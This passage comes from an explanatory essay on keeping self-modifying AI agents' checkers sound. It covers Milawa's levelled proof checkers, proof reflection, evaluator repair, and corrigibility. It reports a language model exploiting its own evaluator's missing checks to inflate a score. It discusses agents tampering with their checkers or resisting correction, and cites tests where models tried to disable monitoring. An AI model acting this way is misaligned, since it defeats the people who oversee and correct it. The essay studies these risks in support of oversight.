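To prove this for Level 2, Davis wrote a function for each shortcut that spells it out in basic steps, and proved that the function always produces a valid Level 1 proof with the right conclusion. One could therefore expand any Level 2 proof into a Level 1 proof, shortcut by shortcut. Milawa never has to do this, because it is enough to have proved that the long proof exists, as Moore emphasises in *Milawa*.

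Level 1 checks the fidelity claim for Level 2, Level 2 checks the claim for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11, which can run a whole search strategy as a single step. Davis did not rely on Level 11 to check itself, because a faulty checker could wrongly approve itself. Level 11 finds the proofs for all the levels, but each proof is accepted only after the level below has checked it. If a fault in Level 11 produced a bad proof, Level 10 would reject it.

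Davis and Myreen report that Milawa took 8.7 hours to check one moderately difficult theorem at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. At Level 1 they couldn't construct the proof, because it used up more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

### Why Löb's theorem does not get in the way

Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from proving, for every φ, that if it proves φ, then φ is true. The fidelity claim is only that Level 1 could also prove anything the new checker accepts, whether or not it is true. For the false statement 0 = 1, this means the new checker accepts a proof only if Level 1 has one too. This leaves open whether Level 1 has one, so Milawa can prove the claim without proving its own consistency.

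This also explains why Milawa doesn't grow weaker with each replacement, as the agent on the ladder from T₇ to T₀ did. Every level proves the same theorems, and the higher levels only prove them faster. Each new checker is compared with Level 1, not with the latest checker, so small departures can't add up as they do in bio-creep.

The drawback is that Milawa can never adopt a checker that proves anything new. The fidelity claim also ensures only that a checker is sound relative to Level 1, not that it is useful. Davis and Myreen note that a checker that accepts no proofs would satisfy the claim.

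Milawa's own proofs don't establish that Level 1 is right. If its axioms were false, it might accept a false fidelity claim. Davis and Myreen therefore used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its source code follows the logic, and that the software running the code executes it correctly. These results show that Milawa never proves a false statement, provided that HOL4 is right, the processor behaves as their mathematical model describes, and 200 lines of unverified C code work correctly. Programmers are now trying something similar for Lean, the language of many recent AI-written proofs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean itself so that people can prove theorems about it. This checker is only 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can check all of Lean's main mathematical library.

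### Adopting a checker that proves more

A better successor might need a stronger logic, which Milawa's test would reject even if the logic were sound. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked instead on a test of whether the new checker's conclusions are true. They built a copy of higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of HOL4, inside HOL itself. For this inner copy, they could prove statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ".

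Gödel's theorem means the outer system has to assume something the inner one doesn't. Fallenstein and Kumar assume there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that a set of that size can serve as a universe of sets. All the theorems of the inner copy are true in that universe. But if each approval requires an extra assumption like this, a series of successors will run out of assumptions, as on the ladder.

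To avoid this, they leave the number of assumptions open. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and can replace any part of itself, including the part that approves replacements. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, protect the file for t updates. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t of these enormous sizes, one inside the other. The system installs v only if it has a proof of

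for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v)

The current version can use the existence of this proof and the assumption L(t + 1) to derive that v is safe for t updates. The current version is therefore safe for t + 1 updates, counting the one that installs v. Each further update needs one more assumption, but every version can use the same rule because t is a variable. People who accept L(t) for every t, which follows from a stronger assumption that set theorists often make, can conclude that the file will survive any number of updates.

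Fallenstein and Kumar carried out this reasoning in HOL4 but did not yet use it in an actual self-modifying system, leaving that for later. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), they were partly trying to find the engineering difficulties, and the most important one had not been obvious from the theory.

### Evaluators with nothing exact to compare

Developers can prove part of what they need to know about a new statistical gate. If they change the betting rule, for example, they can prove that its e-value still has an expected value of at most 1 when the candidate is no better, and a proof checker can check the proof. But they can't prove that a new set of tasks resembles the agent's future work, or that a new score comes closer to what customers want.

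A learned reviewer, such as a language model that reads each proposed edit, is even harder to change safely. The fidelity claim has a proof because "there exists a Level 1 proof" is an exact statement about programs. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a good edit. There is little point in adopting a new reviewer unless it sometimes disagrees with the old one, and when they disagree, the old reviewer's verdict doesn't show which is right.

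Designers can safely add a new gate without any such definition if they keep the old one and require every candidate to pass both. The combined gate accepts nothing that the old gate would have rejected, so the old limit on false acceptances still holds, as long as its assumptions do. Unlike Milawa, this gate gets slower with each revision because it must keep running the old tests. It also becomes less complete. If each new test rejects 10 per cent of the good candidates that passed all the earlier ones, then after ten revisions the gate will accept only about 35 per cent of the good candidates that the original gate accepted.

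Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, let a language model repair its own evaluator, with a fixed outside evaluator as the final authority. One task was to pack circles into a square. At first, the model's evaluator didn't check whether the circles overlapped or stuck out of the square, and the model exploited this to score 35.5 with a solution that the outside evaluator scored 0. The system recorded the disagreement, and the model added the missing checks. The new check tolerated overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻¹², and a later solution exploited that too. After a second repair the two evaluators agreed, and the model then matched the best known result, about 2.636.

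Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement covers only the cases seen so far. The method also depends on an outside evaluator that is already correct. One exists for circles because geometry determines the answer, and the repaired evaluator was an easier-to-run substitute for that existing standard. The gate has no such standard for the coding agent's work on databases.

### Would an agent leave its checker alone?

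So far, the agent has changed its checker only with permission. A capable agent might find a way to change it without permission, so designers want it to have no incentive to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves which agents have an incentive to change their own goals. It distinguishes three kinds of agent by how they evaluate their future.

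| Agent | How it evaluates a possible future | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at that time | It adopts a goal that every outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, as if a modification would not affect its later actions | It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how its modified self would act | It makes only modifications that are harmless by its present goal |

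In one example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it set its own goal to "every outcome is perfect". A hedonistic agent uses the bug at once. A realistic agent doesn't, because it still judges the future by games won, and its later self would no longer try to win.

The proof for realistic agents is by induction. Suppose the agent now acts optimally by its original goal. Choosing its next version is one of its actions. Choosing a version that would act suboptimally in some situation that might arise would lower the expected total, so the agent chooses another. The next version therefore also acts optimally by the original goal, and the same argument applies to the version after that. Like the tiling results, this proof shows that a property persists but doesn't establish that the property was good to begin with.

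The theorem protects the agent's goal but not its checker. Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. A coding agent whose goal is a high score from the gate would likewise have a strong reason to change the gate, though none to change its goal. If its goal were good software instead, it would want an accurate gate, but it might bypass the gate whenever it was convinced the gate was wrong.

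### When small errors grow

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may fall short of the best by up to ε in each decision. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at every step and discounts the future, so that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1. The most it can earn, measured in this way, is 1/(1 − γ). After t steps in which it could modify itself, its loss compared with an agent that could not may be of the order of

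min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1 / (1 − γ) )

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent can earn at most 100. The formula gives a loss of 0.01 at the start, 1.5 after 500 steps, and the full 100 after about 920.

The loss grows because of the discounting. Suppose a modification would ruin everything from step 1,000 onwards. The agent now values that loss at 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004, which is less than the error it may make, so it may make the change. An agent that can't modify itself has to decide again at step 1,000, when the loss is no longer discounted, but the modified agent may by then have a rule that makes it continue anyway.

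By contrast, Tětek and colleagues prove that self-modification adds nothing to the worst-case loss when an agent has a slightly wrong goal or slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, but always finds the best action given that goal and those beliefs. This loss doesn't grow with time, but it can be large from the start. With γ = 0.99 again, an error of 0.01 in the goal gives a bound of 2 out of 100, while the same error in the beliefs gives a bound of 99.5.

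These are worst cases, and they don't predict how an actual agent would behave. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. Tětek and colleagues see their result as another reason to research how people could correct such an agent.

### An agent that accepts correction

A realistic agent resists correction. If its designers gave it the wrong goal and want to replace that goal, the agent judges the replacement by its current goal and finds it worse. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" for the property it lacks. A corrigible agent lets its designers correct it or shut it down, and does not try to deceive them or disable the means of correction.

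Getting the agent to accept correction by rewarding it is harder than it seems. Suppose the coding agent, judging by its present goal, expects a value of 100 if it carries on and 20 if its designers correct it. It will then give up anything worth less than 80 to prevent the correction. The designers could add a bonus for being corrected. If they set it at 90, the agent gains by provoking a correction, for instance by misbehaving. If they set it at exactly 80, the agent neither resists correction nor seeks it. But it also has no reason to repair a broken off switch, or to build one into its successor, if doing so would set back its goal even slightly. Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this kind for an agent with a shutdown button and found none that met all their requirements.

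Indifference would therefore not be enough for a self-modifying agent, whose protected layer has to survive many changes to everything around it. Today's language-model agents do not fit any of these models closely, but in tests some have tried to disable a monitoring mechanism that stood in the way of a goal they had been told to pursue. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported this in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). Designers therefore have to deny an agent access to its checker rather than rely on its motives to keep it away.

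### A fixed checker or outside approval

If the agent has no access to the checker, designers can either freeze the checker or have someone other than the agent approve each revision. The better choice depends on the part of the checker. A proof checker hardly needs updating, and neither does the arithmetic of an error budget, because the rules of logic and arithmetic stay the same when the agent takes on new work. Test tasks, scores and learned reviewers do become outdated, and an agent that improves every day will eventually do most of its work outside what they cover. If designers freeze these parts, the theorem stays true but becomes less and less relevant to the agent's work.

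Outside approval is practical because a gate needs revising much less often than the agent does. An agent may edit itself ten times a day, while its gate may need new test tasks only every few months. Milawa also suggests where the approvers should look first. Suppose they run the old and new gates on 1,000 recorded candidates, and the new gate accepts 12 that the old one rejected. The revision could have introduced a false acceptance only in these 12 cases, so people can examine each one closely. Candidates that only the old gate accepted matter less for safety, since wrongly rejecting one only means missing an improvement.

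The fidelity claim covers every possible proof, but this comparison covers only the 1,000 candidates, which came from an agent that was trying to pass the old gate. Once the new gate is in use, the agent will learn what the new gate accepts. The approvers should therefore also test the new gate with candidates designed to fool it, and check that people can still stop the agent and reverse its changes. Pu and colleagues found that researchers studying revised improvement mechanisms focus on gains in capability, and less on whether safety constraints and human intervention still work as well as before.

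The agent can still help by drafting the new tasks, just as Level 11 found the proofs for Milawa's lower levels. But while Level 1 can check a proof from an untrusted source with only 800 lines of code, people reviewing the agent's draft have to know the work well enough to notice what the draft leaves out.
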